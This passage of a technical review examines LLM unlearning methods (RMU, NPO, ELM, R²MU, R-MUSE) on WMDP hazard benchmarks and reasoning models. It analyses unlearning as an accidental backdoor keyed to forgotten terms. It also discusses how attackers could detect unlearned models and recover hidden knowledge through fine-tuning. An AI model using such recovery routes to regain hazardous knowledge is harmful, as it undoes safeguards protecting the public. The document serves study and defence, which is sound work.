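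| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO + KL | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO + MSE | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO + KL | 27.1 | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| DPO + MSE | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO + KL | 26.8 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 27.1 | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

RSV is the variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activation. The last six rows are preference-based methods, which make the forgotten answers less likely. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. KL and MSE are two ways to penalize changes in the model's output on retain text. The last column is for the remedy the paper proposes.

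The paper reports that models lose an average of 23.3% of their original accuracy with the three RMU-type methods and 43.3% with the six preference-based ones. (The accuracies in the table give about 22% for the RMU-type methods.) The ordinary scores don't indicate losses this large. All nine models score similarly on WMDP and lose at most five points on plain MMLU, but DPO + MSE drops to the level of guessing when the question contains one irrelevant virus name.

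The claim that RMU-type methods are consistently more robust is a little too strong, since NPO + MSE and Adaptive RMU are nearly equal, at 43.2% and 43.3%. The choice of retain penalty also has a large effect, with no obvious pattern. NPO does far better with MSE than with KL, while the opposite is true for DPO.

The experimenters used a model that measures similarity of meaning to compare two-word phrases from the forget set with the documents they came from. The closer a phrase was in meaning to its document, the more accuracy the unlearned models lost when the phrase appeared in a harmless question.

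With RMU at layer 7, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the steering coefficient $c$ rose, and Adaptive RMU showed the same trend for its multiplier $\beta$. Deeper layers need a larger $c$ for unlearning to work, so this trend is a reason to apply RMU at an early layer. A developer who tunes $c$ only on WMDP and plain MMLU would not notice the drop in accuracy on the altered questions.

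### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

The paper explains these losses by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone tampers with part of a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, then produces an output the attacker chose. In RMU's training, the forget set corresponds to the tampered data, its terms to the triggers, and the random vector $cu$ to the chosen output.

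A harmless question that contains a trigger can set off the same response as a hazardous one, although nobody intends the harm and the model gains no new malicious ability. The retain term counts as a defence against the backdoor, but presumably a weak one. Wikitext seldom contains the triggers, so training rarely penalizes the response in harmless contexts.

The paper also concludes that unlearning hides knowledge rather than erasing it. The partial recovery in the RMU version of Zephyr is more direct evidence of this than the losses on MMLU. Those losses do not establish it, since a model could have both acquired a trigger and lost the knowledge.

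Preference-based methods set no target for the activations, so it is less obvious why they should create triggers. The paper's argument starts from a small random vector with variance $\mu$ in each entry, added to the activation $z$ of a forget text. On average this changes the loss $\ell$ on that text to approximately

$$\ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to $z$. If the loss curves upward in every direction around $z$, the added term is positive. Scrambling activations therefore raises the loss on forget texts. Preference-based methods raise it directly, and the paper treats the two families as equivalent for that reason.

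That last step is weak, because noise raises the loss but other things can too. In the experiments, layer 8 was less sensitive to added noise after either kind of unlearning, which gives the comparison some support. But a simpler explanation may be enough. If a method penalizes a model's normal output on thousands of passages full of virus names, the model can learn to react to the names.

The paper assumes that a forgotten term in a harmless question adds a small, normally distributed error to the question's activations, with mean zero and variance $\eta$. Under a linear approximation of the later layers, like the one Dang and colleagues used, the change in the output is also normally distributed, with variance proportional to $\eta$. A term that disturbs the activations more therefore makes the answer more erratic.

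This assumption is hard to reconcile with the backdoor account, in which a trigger pushes the activation toward one particular vector, because such a push would not average out to zero. As evidence for the assumption, the paper plots the changes in activation along the two directions in which they vary most and finds them centred near zero. But principal component analysis, the standard way of finding these directions, subtracts the average first, so the plot may be centred for that reason alone.

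### Training with noise

The proposed remedy is Random Noise Augmentation, or RNA. During unlearning, the program adds a small random vector $\delta$ to the frozen model's activations on retain text. For RMU, the retain term becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a'(x_r) - (a(x_r) + \delta)\rVert^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I).$$

For preference-based methods, the noisy activation passes through the rest of the frozen model, and the resulting output serves as the retain target. The change affects one layer and needs no extra passes through the model. It is meant to make activations with a trigger harder to distinguish from activations without one, so that a single term no longer makes the output unreadable.

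The paper reports that, on Zephyr, the noise restored an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for RMU-type methods and 51.7% for preference-based ones, but results varied widely between methods. Adaptive RMU rose from 43.3% to 56.6%, almost its score on plain MMLU, while RMU itself gained only five points and NPO + MSE only three. Plain MMLU scores hardly changed, and WMDP scores rose by up to about three points, so the models forgot slightly less. On eight other tests, which covered areas such as truthfulness and common sense, most changes were small, and the largest was a fall of 2.6 points.

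Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, were less reliable. Both helped RMU a little but made Adaptive RMU worse.

When the experimenters inserted other phrases of 2 to 16 words, chosen for their similarity to forget documents, the noise improved DPO + MSE by about 20 to 30 points but improved the RMU-type methods very little. So for RMU, the large average improvement may hold only for the one virus name.

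The mathematics offers less support than the paper suggests. If $r$ is the ratio of the loss gradient with the term in the question to the gradient without it, both measured by length, the probability that an RNA model resists the effect of the term is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right].$$

More noise in training raises this probability, but it can never exceed one half. The paper nevertheless describes the result as holding "with high probability". (The steps of the proof lead to $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ rather than $1+r$, which alters the values but not the ceiling.)

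The theorem also assumes that the finished model's own activations carry fresh noise, whereas the program adds noise only to the training targets. For RMU this difference is important. Averaged over $\delta$, the noisy penalty is

$$\lVert a' - a\rVert^2 + d\,\nu,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. The second term does not depend on the weights, so the noise leaves the average objective unchanged and only makes individual updates more erratic. That may still help, but the theorem does not explain how. The case for RNA rests on the measurements.

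RNA also makes unlearning less secure. When the experimenters fine-tuned the unlearned models on forget texts, those trained with noise regained the knowledge faster. Fine-tuning on Wikitext also generally restored more of the knowledge in the models trained with noise.

### Making fluency part of the goal

RMU's loss contains no term for what the model should write about the forgotten subject. Gandikota and colleagues designed ELM to fill that gap: the model should write fluent text, but text that shows no knowledge. The method uses the original model as a judge. It runs the model on a forget passage with a prefix that presents the text as an expert's, with a prefix that presents it as a novice's, and with no prefix. For each possible next token $x$, it combines the three probabilities into a target:

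$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \;\propto\; P(x)\left(\frac{P_{\text{novice}}(x)}{P_{\text{expert}}(x)}\right)^{s}.$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the change. RMU's predecessor CUT drew the same contrast, but in the activations rather than the output.

Suppose the model is continuing "Montenegro writes" and only two words are possible. It gives "historical" a probability of 0.6 and "various" 0.4. With the expert prefix the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and with the novice prefix 0.2 and 0.8. For $s = 1$, "historical" gets $0.6 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.15$ and "various" gets $0.4 \times 0.8/0.2 = 1.6$. After rescaling, the target is about 9% for "historical" and 91% for "various". The sentence can still continue grammatically, but it has become vague.

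The full loss has three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{fluency}}.$$

The erase term trains the new model to match the target on forget texts, and the retain term trains it to match the original model on other texts. Training with the erase term alone can make smaller models produce incoherent text, probably because it trains them only on passages from real documents, whereas in use they have to continue their own sentences. For the fluency term, the program generates a continuation of a forget prompt from the target probabilities, then trains the new model to continue the prompt in the same way. Training changes only small matrices added to the early layers (low-rank adapters).

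Gandikota and colleagues measure fluency with a metric they call reverse perplexity. The unlearned model writes up to 500 tokens in response to each WMDP question, and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, computes the perplexity of that text. Lower perplexity counts as more fluent.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
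| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM without the fluency term | 27.6 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 71.2 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 49.4 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 33.3 | 57.2 | 4.5 |

On Zephyr, a typical token of RMU's output was about a quarter as probable as one from the original model, and ELM closed most of that gap. Without its fluency term, ELM did worse than RMU. The term made little difference in the larger Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B.

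The figures for Llama-3-8B are harder to believe. RMU scored better than the original model and slightly better than ELM. Repetition lowers perplexity, which could explain why RMU beat the original model. RMU had unlearned much less, so fewer of its replies may have been garbled, but that cannot explain this result.

Gandikota and colleagues' own tests show how misleading reverse perplexity can be. They trained one version of ELM with random targets in place of the erase target and random Wikipedia text in place of the fluency text. The sample they print from it is the word "crefactor" repeated with a running number, yet this version scored 9.54, better than full ELM's 11.0 in the same comparison. Another version, whose sample is a grammatical refusal to discuss an unrelated topic, scored worse, at 13.1. One sample is weak evidence about an average over many replies, but a human reader or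 a language-model judge clearly needs to assess the output as well.

Text can also be fluent without making much sense. Full ELM generated this reply to a question about how the genomes of two virus families affect vaccine development: "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant. But again, vaccine development is very crucial." Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes lacks coherent meaning. Under the definition of readability used here, such a reply meets the standard for grammar but only partly meets the standard for coherence.

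### Recognizing an unlearned model by its text

Garbled output also shows that someone has altered the model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, a small older model, to compute the perplexity of Yi-34B's replies before and after RMU. The distribution shifted clearly on 3,000 WMDP questions, but they could not tell the two distributions apart on 3,000 MMLU questions.

They then trained a small classifier to tell whether a reply came from the original model or the unlearned one, using equal numbers of replies to WMDP and MMLU questions. On new WMDP questions, the classifier was right between 91% and 95% of the time for the four models they tested with RMU, where guessing would give 50%. On new MMLU questions, its accuracy was 54% for Zephyr, 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, 77% for Qwen2.5-14B and 96% for Yi-34B. Ordinary answers can therefore carry traces of RMU that don't show up in a perplexity score.

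Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. But they tested only four models, which is too few to support that conclusion well, and unlearning was no easier to detect in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. RMU also needs different settings for different models, which could explain part of the difference.

NPO left much stronger traces in the text than RMU did. Even for Zephyr, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time on every kind of prompt, because NPO had also degraded the answers to unrelated questions. When the classifier was given the final activations instead of the text, it detected RMU almost perfectly too.

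Chen and colleagues worry that an attacker could use such a detector to find models worth attacking, then spend computing time recovering the unlearned knowledge. The threat is real but narrower than the detector's accuracies suggest, because training the detector requires replies from both the original and the unlearned model, and an attacker who has the original has no reason to attack the unlearned one.

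A classifier that works on models it was not trained on is more worrying. Classifiers that took activations as input sometimes did this. One trained on Zephyr detected RMU in Yi-34B with 99% accuracy, but one trained on Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance on the other models.

Once an attacker knows that a model has unlearned something, the model's outputs can also help reveal what it was. Chen and colleagues could tell prompts on the forgotten subject from other prompts with more than 70% accuracy, using features such as how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities.

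### When gibberish is an acceptable answer

A developer might argue that garbled text does no harm on a hazardous subject. Someone who wants help with a weapon gets nothing usable, and nobody will mistake the text for information, as they might with a fluent false answer. This position is reasonable for requests that no legitimate user makes. A company that serves the model over the internet could also detect the garbled text and show an ordinary refusal instead.

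RMU affects too wide an area for the argument to hold. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe, expert-level questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on topics close to those in WMDP. RMU lowered Zephyr's score from 98% to 47% on the biology questions and from 96% to 46% on the cybersecurity questions, although its MMLU score fell by only about one point and its score on MMLU's school and college biology questions by about three. Llama-3-8B's score on the new biology questions fell from 100% to 26%, but its MMLU score also fell by 20 points, so RMU had damaged that model generally.

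The sets are small, and only language models checked the biology questions, but a fall of 51 points is far larger than chance would produce with 100 questions. Oddly, though, Zephyr originally answered 98% of these expert questions correctly and only 72% of the school and college ones, so the right options may have been easy to spot without expert knowledge. If so, the fall would partly reflect the model no longer being able to process the question, as the trigger account predicts.

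Readable output would not solve this problem. On the same biology questions, the ELM version of Zephyr scored 28% and the NPO version 26%, both lower than the RMU version. A microbiology student might even be better off with gibberish, which is obviously a failure, than with a fluent wrong answer. Neither kind of failure has any safety benefit when a question merely mentions a virus.

In privacy cases, gibberish can defeat the purpose of unlearning. If a chatbot writes normally about everyone except one private person, users can guess that someone asked for that person's data to be removed. A model never trained on the data would output a readable guess or a statement that it has no information. Unreadable text therefore fails the strict standard of matching a model retrained without the data, even when it reveals none of the facts.

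## What happens to reasoning

Unlearning in a reasoning model has to deal with both the reasoning trace and the final answer. It can change how the model reasons about the forgotten subject, neighbouring subjects, and unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Researchers have measured the effects on the forgotten subject and on mathematics fairly well, but they have much less evidence on neighbouring subjects.

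### Why a trace is harder to clean

Suppose a reasoning model has unlearned facts about Carmen Montenegro and answers that it doesn't know her genre. If its reasoning trace contains "she is known for historical fiction", anyone who can read the trace can learn the fact. A test that scores only final answers would count this as successful unlearning. The leaked fact can also influence the answer, since every later token depends on the trace.

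The same dependence makes long reasoning fragile. If a problem takes 100 steps and a single error ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.995 would solve about 61% of such problems. If unlearning lowers that probability to 0.99, the model would solve about 37%, although a test of single steps would show a loss of only half a percentage point. Real reasoning models are less brittle because they often correct their mistakes, writing something like "wait" and going back, but unlearning could damage this self-correction too.

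### Leaks on the forgotten subject

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe *Reasoning Model Unlearning* as the first systematic study of the problem. They applied RMU to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. DeepSeek made both by training existing models on traces from its larger model, R1. The unlearning run used 2,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, with Wikitext as the retain set.

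RMU suppressed correct final answers in the reasoning models as well as it does in ordinary models. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 61.8% to 30.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 30.6% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

To grade the traces, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o3-mini each question, the correct answer and the unlearned model's text. The judge put each trace into one of four categories:

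| Category | Content of the trace | Share after RMU, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Irrelevant, repetitive or uninformative | 80.3% |
| C2 | Adds facts or inferences relevant to the question | 2.6% |
| C3 | Correctly rules out a wrong option | 2.3% |
| C4 | Indicates, supports or analyses the right answer | 14.8% |

Everything except C1 counts as a leak. After unlearning, 19.7% of the smaller model's traces and 31.2% of the larger model's leaked, down from 72.5% and 86.5%. RMU removed most of the leakage, but about one trace in seven from the smaller model still pointed to the right answer.

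In one printed example, a virology question, the RMU model's trace supports option C, the correct answer, but its final answer is A. Explanations from unlearned checkpoints also contain contradictions. One plausible reason that knowledge leaks into the trace is that RMU's forget texts are research papers. A trace that begins "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out" reads very differently and may not always trigger the response that training attached to the papers.

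The estimate for the larger model stayed between 31% and 34% with o1 and o4-mini as judges in place of o3-mini, and with a simpler yes-or-no question. This agreement is a little surprising, because the yes-or-no question covers only support for the right answer and should have caught fewer traces than C2 to C4 together. All three judges are OpenAI models, so they may make the same mistakes.

Testing one trace per question understates the risk, because the program picks tokens partly at random and a user can ask again. When Wang and colleagues drew 15 traces per question and counted a question as leaked if any trace leaked, the figures after RMU rose to 27.4% and 40.4%.

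They also tried two simple remedies. ZeroThink starts the model's reply with an empty reasoning trace, as if the thinking were already over, but the model often reasoned anyway in the text that followed. The other remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which reasoning models use to reconsider, though a model can reveal a fact without reconsidering first. Neither remedy lowered leakage by more than four points, and the penalty also lowered mathematics scores by about six points.

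### Losses in mathematics and science

Mathematics has nothing to do with the WMDP forget texts, so a fall in mathematics scores is damage to an unrelated skill. Wang and colleagues used AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. They added GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores before and after RMU were:

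| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.3 → 26.0 | 86.0 → 86.4 | 38.9 → 36.0 | 53.0 → 46.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 53.3 → 33.3 | 93.8 → 72.9 | 50.0 → 40.5 | 73.4 → 68.2 |

The 14-billion-parameter model lost 21 points on MATH-500, or about 105 problems, which is far more than chance would produce. The smaller model lost no points. The comparison covers only two models, built on different base models, so the difference could be due to size, architecture or the settings of the run.

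MMLU scores did not indicate the damage. The larger model lost its mathematical ability, but its MMLU score fell less than that of the smaller model, which kept its ability. GPQA includes biology questions, so some of the loss on that test may come from forgetting the targeted subject or related ones rather than from weaker reasoning in general.

Results with a second forget set suggest that the damage to reasoning comes from RMU itself rather than from anything specific to biology. Wang and colleagues repeated the unlearning with STAR-1, a collection of safety examples written for reasoning models. The larger model then scored 33.3% on AIME and 72.2% on MATH-500, almost exactly the same as after unlearning WMDP. The retain term in RMU's loss protects activations on Wikipedia text, which rarely resembles a worked solution, so the loss does little to preserve mathematical reasoning traces.

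NPO did far worse, reducing the 14-billion-parameter model's scores to zero on all three tests. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, so a zero there suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers.

### R²MU, term by term

Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU (Reasoning-aware Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), keeps RMU's loss and adds two terms:

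$$L = L_{\text{RMU}} + w_t\,L_{\text{trace}} + w_m\,L_{\text{maths}}.$$

The trace term extends the random target to the model's own reasoning about the forget texts. The program cuts each forget passage into $N$ pieces of equal length and puts the marker that opens a trace in front of each piece. The model responds with a trace $r_i$ for each piece, and the training pushes the activations on these traces toward the usual target:

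$$L_{\text{trace}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert a'(r_i) - c\,u\rVert^2\right].$$

The other new term works like RMU's retain term, with worked mathematics in place of Wikipedia. It uses LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and penalizes any change in the activations on those traces:

$$L_{\text{maths}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\lVert a'(r) - a(r)\rVert^2 .$$

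Traces on every subject share an opening marker, a conversational tone and words such as "hmm" and "wait". If the training scrambles traces about viruses and nothing protects other traces, the weights can learn to scramble anything that looks like a trace. The results without the mathematics term are consistent with this:

| Model and method | Leaking traces | WMDP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
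|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, without the maths term | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| 8B, full R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| 14B, without the maths term | 0.8 | 31.0 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| 14B, full R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |

The model in the first row solves none of the problems in three reasoning tests. This damage does not show in its MMLU score, which is within half a point of its score after ordinary RMU.

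Wang and colleagues also varied the two weights on the smaller model. With $w_t = 1$, raising $w_m$ from 0.25 to 1 lifted the MATH-500 score from 40.0% to 84.2%, and leakage stayed at about 1%. With $w_t = 0.25$, the model kept its mathematical ability at every value of $w_m$, but about 19% of traces leaked, hardly fewer than with RMU. With $w_t = 1.5$, no trace leaked, but the best MATH-500 score was 80.0%. So the method works within a fairly narrow range of weights, which a developer has to find for each model. They acknowledge that the extra terms make tuning harder.

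R²MU comes close to the original models on mathematics, but it does not repair the rest of RMU's damage, and MMLU scores remain about five to seven points below their original level. Final-answer accuracy on WMDP is no lower than with RMU. Training also takes longer, at 44 minutes instead of 9 for the smaller model. With 15 traces per question, leakage rises to 7.5% in the smaller model and 5.4% in the larger one.

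R²MU also destroys reasoning on the forgotten subject, and the near-zero leakage does not reflect this damage. One printed R²MU trace begins "this the question. Wait, no, wait, no, I think the..." and continues in that way. The grading scheme puts repetitive and irrelevant text in C1, the category for success, so a model gets a perfect score if all its traces on the subject are gibberish. R²MU does preserve reasoning in mathematics and, judging by GPQA, in science.

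The mathematics scores may also overstate how well the method preserves reasoning. LIMO consists of the same kind of problem as AIME and MATH-500, so these tests measure reasoning where the training protected it most directly. GPQA is a better check of whether the protection extends to other subjects, and the scores there are encouraging, but nobody has shown that training on a small set of mathematics problems would protect reasoning about law or medicine.

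After unlearning with STAR-1, R²MU models responded safely to an average of 84% to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 64% to 70% for RMU models and 52% to 60% for the original models. A separate model classified the responses and would presumably label incoherent text as safe, so these gains may partly reflect unreadable replies.

### R²MU in other hands

Two groups have since tested R²MU on R-TOFU, a version of the benchmark of invented authors that adds a reasoning trace to each answer. Their results differ considerably.

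In the harsher test, from *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B on all the invented authors and then used R²MU to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. No facts remained in the answers and almost none in the traces, but the model's output collapsed into incoherent tokens on 95%, 100% and 99.3% of the forget questions, respectively. Asked what had inspired one author to write about health, the model repeated "to become" and line breaks. It never wrote the marker that closes a trace, so it never reached an answer.

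This differs from the leaks that Wang and colleagues found after RMU. A model that cannot finish its trace reveals nothing, but it keeps generating until it hits a length limit, while the user pays or waits. Such collapse can also occur without misdirection. When Maccoby and Wang trained the model to answer that it didn't know, up to 48% of the replies that didn't reveal the secret were incoherent.

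They also measured what remained outside the forget set, using a score that combines questions about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts. The score fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585, a loss of 26% to 30%. The other authors are neighbouring topics and most world facts are unrelated, so the combined score cannot show how much of the damage is in each. Its parts measure overlap with the right answer, similarity to the original output, or variety of wording, but not whether the reasoning is valid.

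Maccoby and Wang use the comparison to promote their own method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and rewrites traces as the model produces them. They used R²MU's published code, but Wang and colleagues' results show that the outcome depends strongly on $w_t$ and $w_m$, so different values might have prevented some of the collapse.

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, found milder damage and much weaker forgetting. They trained their own version of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the invented authors and scored forgetting from 0 to 1. R²MU reached 0.41 to 0.51 for answers and 0.45 to 0.57 for traces, so a good part of the knowledge still came out. Its effect on unrelated skills was uneven. GSM8K is a test of arithmetic word problems at school level:

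| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7 | 51.9 | 52 |
| R²MU, 1% of authors | 49.2 | 37.0 | 185 |
| R²MU, 5% of authors | 57.5 | 48.3 | 58 |
| R²MU, 10% of authors | 56.6 | 48.7 | 57 |

The smallest forget set did the most harm, so damage did not grow with the amount to forget. The settings of each run probably mattered more than the number of authors in the forget set.

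NPO again scored zero on the mathematics test and did about as well as guessing on MMLU. NPO may not have caused this, because Li, Chen and Ding found that the fine-tuned model R-TOFU's makers had published was already broken before any unlearning. It scored zero on GSM8K and 23.6% on MMLU, with a perplexity of 603. Their NPO models scored almost the same, with perplexities of 612 to 883, and so did several models trained to refuse. Something in the training recipe these methods share could have caused the collapse. But Wang and colleagues also reported a zero for NPO on a different forget set, so NPO is probably at least partly responsible.

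The two tests suggest that R²MU can either make a model forget thoroughly or keep its traces readable, depending on the strength of the training. However, the forgetting scores are not directly comparable, because Maccoby and Wang rejected the benchmark's original measures as biased and used their own.

Li, Chen and Ding also provide the clearest evidence on neighbouring topics. They chose 260 questions about private details of public figures that the models could answer from memory. Half formed the forget set, and the other half, mostly about similar material, tested what the models retained. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R²MU lowered accuracy on the forgotten half from 80% to 35% and on the retained half from 79% to 70%. The reasoning traces still leaked information, though the leakage score fell from 0.79 to 0.45.

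R²MU did far more harm to a newer model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell from 82% to 25% on the forgotten half, but also from 78% to 26% on the retained half. The model stopped writing an explicit reasoning trace, as both models did after NPO. R²MU's results on one model evidently don't reliably predict its results on another.

These questions test recall of facts about other people, which needs little reasoning. There is still no good test of whether a reasoning model that has unlearned a hazardous subject can work through a safe problem in a related field, such as plant virology. Diamant and colleagues came closest with their safe biology questions, but they gave them to ordinary models as multiple-choice items.

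### Models that reason about images

Models that take images as well as text have the same problem, and faces and photographs can also prompt them to recall a fact they were trained to forget. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, built from an existing set of personal profiles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a chain of reasoning for each question, a smaller Gemini model checked it, and human experts reviewed the results.

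Their leakage score is the average of the share of traces that contain the forgotten detail word for word, such as "Japan" for a person's residence, and the share in which Gemini recognizes it in another form, such as "He lives in Tokyo". They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL, after fine-tuning both on all the profiles.

The table gives results for forgetting 5% of the profiles, with accuracy measured on a classification task. The retained profiles cover a neighbouring topic. R-MUSE is the method the paper proposes. R²MU forgot little in this test.

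| Model and method | Accuracy, forgotten profiles | Leakage score, forgotten profiles | Accuracy, retained profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 51.7 | 78.5 | 46.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, R²MU | 47.2 | 51.2 | 42.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, R-MUSE | 20.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, original | 60.7 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, R²MU | 57.0 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, R-MUSE | 32.5 | 48.2 | 54.0 |

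Li, Yao and colleagues write in their introduction that methods designed for reasoning models badly impair reasoning in this setting, but their *Supplemental Material* says that R²MU preserves utility well and is "overly conservative" in unlearning. The figures in the table fit the second description better. They may also reflect the adaptation, since Li, Yao and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, applied the trace loss to the answer tokens and to the component that feeds image information into the language model. Because the method was adapted and tested on new models, its weak result doesn't show that the original idea fails on images.

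R-MUSE alters activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. Beforehand, it compares activations on refusals with activations on the model's usual answers and traces, and extracts the main direction in which they differ. It then compares step-by-step solutions with direct answers to retained questions to find a set of directions associated with reasoning. It removes any part of the refusal direction that overlaps with these reasoning directions. In two dimensions, if refusal pointed along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and reasoning along $(1, 0)$, R-MUSE would steer along $(0, 0.8)$.

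For each question, the program measures what share of the question's activation lies along the reasoning directions. If the share is below 0.85, the program treats the question as possibly related to the forget set and rotates the activation toward the steering direction; otherwise, it leaves the activation unchanged.

Tests that removed parts of the method support its design. Without the reasoning directions, accuracy on retained profiles in Qwen-2.5-VL fell from 54% to 34%. When the program built the refusal direction from answers alone, without the traces, the leakage score rose from 48 to 76. As in Wang and colleagues' study, a method prepared without traces does little to clean them.

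Removing the overlap protects reasoning less than one might think, however. The rotation keeps the activation's length fixed, so whatever it adds along the steering direction has to come from somewhere else. A theorem in the supplement shows that the part of the activation along the reasoning directions shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the steering direction and $\lambda$ is the fraction of that angle covered. Halfway through a right angle, the factor is 0.71. At the end it is zero. When steering is active, reasoning therefore does weaken, and the real safeguard is the rule that decides when to steer. Even with all this, R-MUSE leaves a leakage score of 39 to 52 on forgotten profiles across the 5% and 10% settings, and someone with the weights could simply switch it off.

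### A target with a meaning

All these methods either scramble activations or try to limit the scrambling. *Beyond Forgetting* examines what happens if the target vector has a meaning. Its method RAd adds a multiple of a chosen vector $v$ to the original activation, so that the target for forget text is $a + c\,v$. A companion method, RAb, removes a concept instead. Its target is

$$a - c\,(a \cdot v)\,v ,$$

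which with $c = 1$ subtracts everything the activation contains along $v$.

To find a vector for truthfulness, *Beyond Forgetting* collects true and false answers, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, become $v$. The hypothesis is that this vector obscures the forgotten knowledge just as effectively as a random one, while also pushing the model toward truthfulness.

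On the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the truthfulness vector raised Zephyr's score from 39.0% to 44.9% and Mistral-7B's from 28.2% to 34.1%. A random vector changed these scores by less than a point. With the truthfulness vector, WMDP accuracy fell to 28.2% for Zephyr and 25.0% for Mistral-7B. Removing the concept with RAb lowered Zephyr's truthfulness score to 26.1%. Some of the gain from the truthfulness vector may come from overlap, because the single-answer test draws on the same pool of questions as the data used to find the vector.

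For mathematics, the experimenters built vectors from GSM8K problems. One vector captures the difference that a request to reason step by step makes to the activations, and another the difference that five worked examples make. They then tested the unlearned models on plain problems, with no such request and no examples:

| Model and target | GSM8K | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 15.8 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
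| Zephyr-7B, random vector | 15.1 | 54.2 | 25.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, step-by-step vector | 17.4 | 55.0 | 25.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, five-example vector | 17.0 | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 10.1 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random vector | 6.8 | 69.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step vector | 21.5 | 62.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five-example vector | 47.2 | 58.7 | 41.6 |

Zephyr hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 37 points with the five-example vector, but the original model scores 81.8% when its prompt includes five examples. The vector therefore brings out part of an ability the model already had, and the low starting score reflects the bare prompt more than the model's mathematical ability.

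*Beyond Forgetting* reports that larger gains in reasoning generally came with larger losses on what it calls the unlearning tasks, which include both MMLU and WMDP. In Qwen2.5-7B the loss was in general knowledge. The five-example vector lowered the MMLU score by 13 points, compared with three for the random vector. It also caused more forgetting than the random vector, which barely lowered WMDP accuracy in this model, so part of the extra MMLU loss could come from stronger unlearning rather than from better mathematics.

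These results concern only unrelated tasks, since nobody graded how the models reasoned about biology or related subjects. The training added the vector to texts about biology and cybersecurity, yet it also changed answers to arithmetic problems, such as word problems about apples, that contain no forgotten terms. Misdirection therefore affects more than the harmless questions containing a forgotten term, where some spillover had already been seen.

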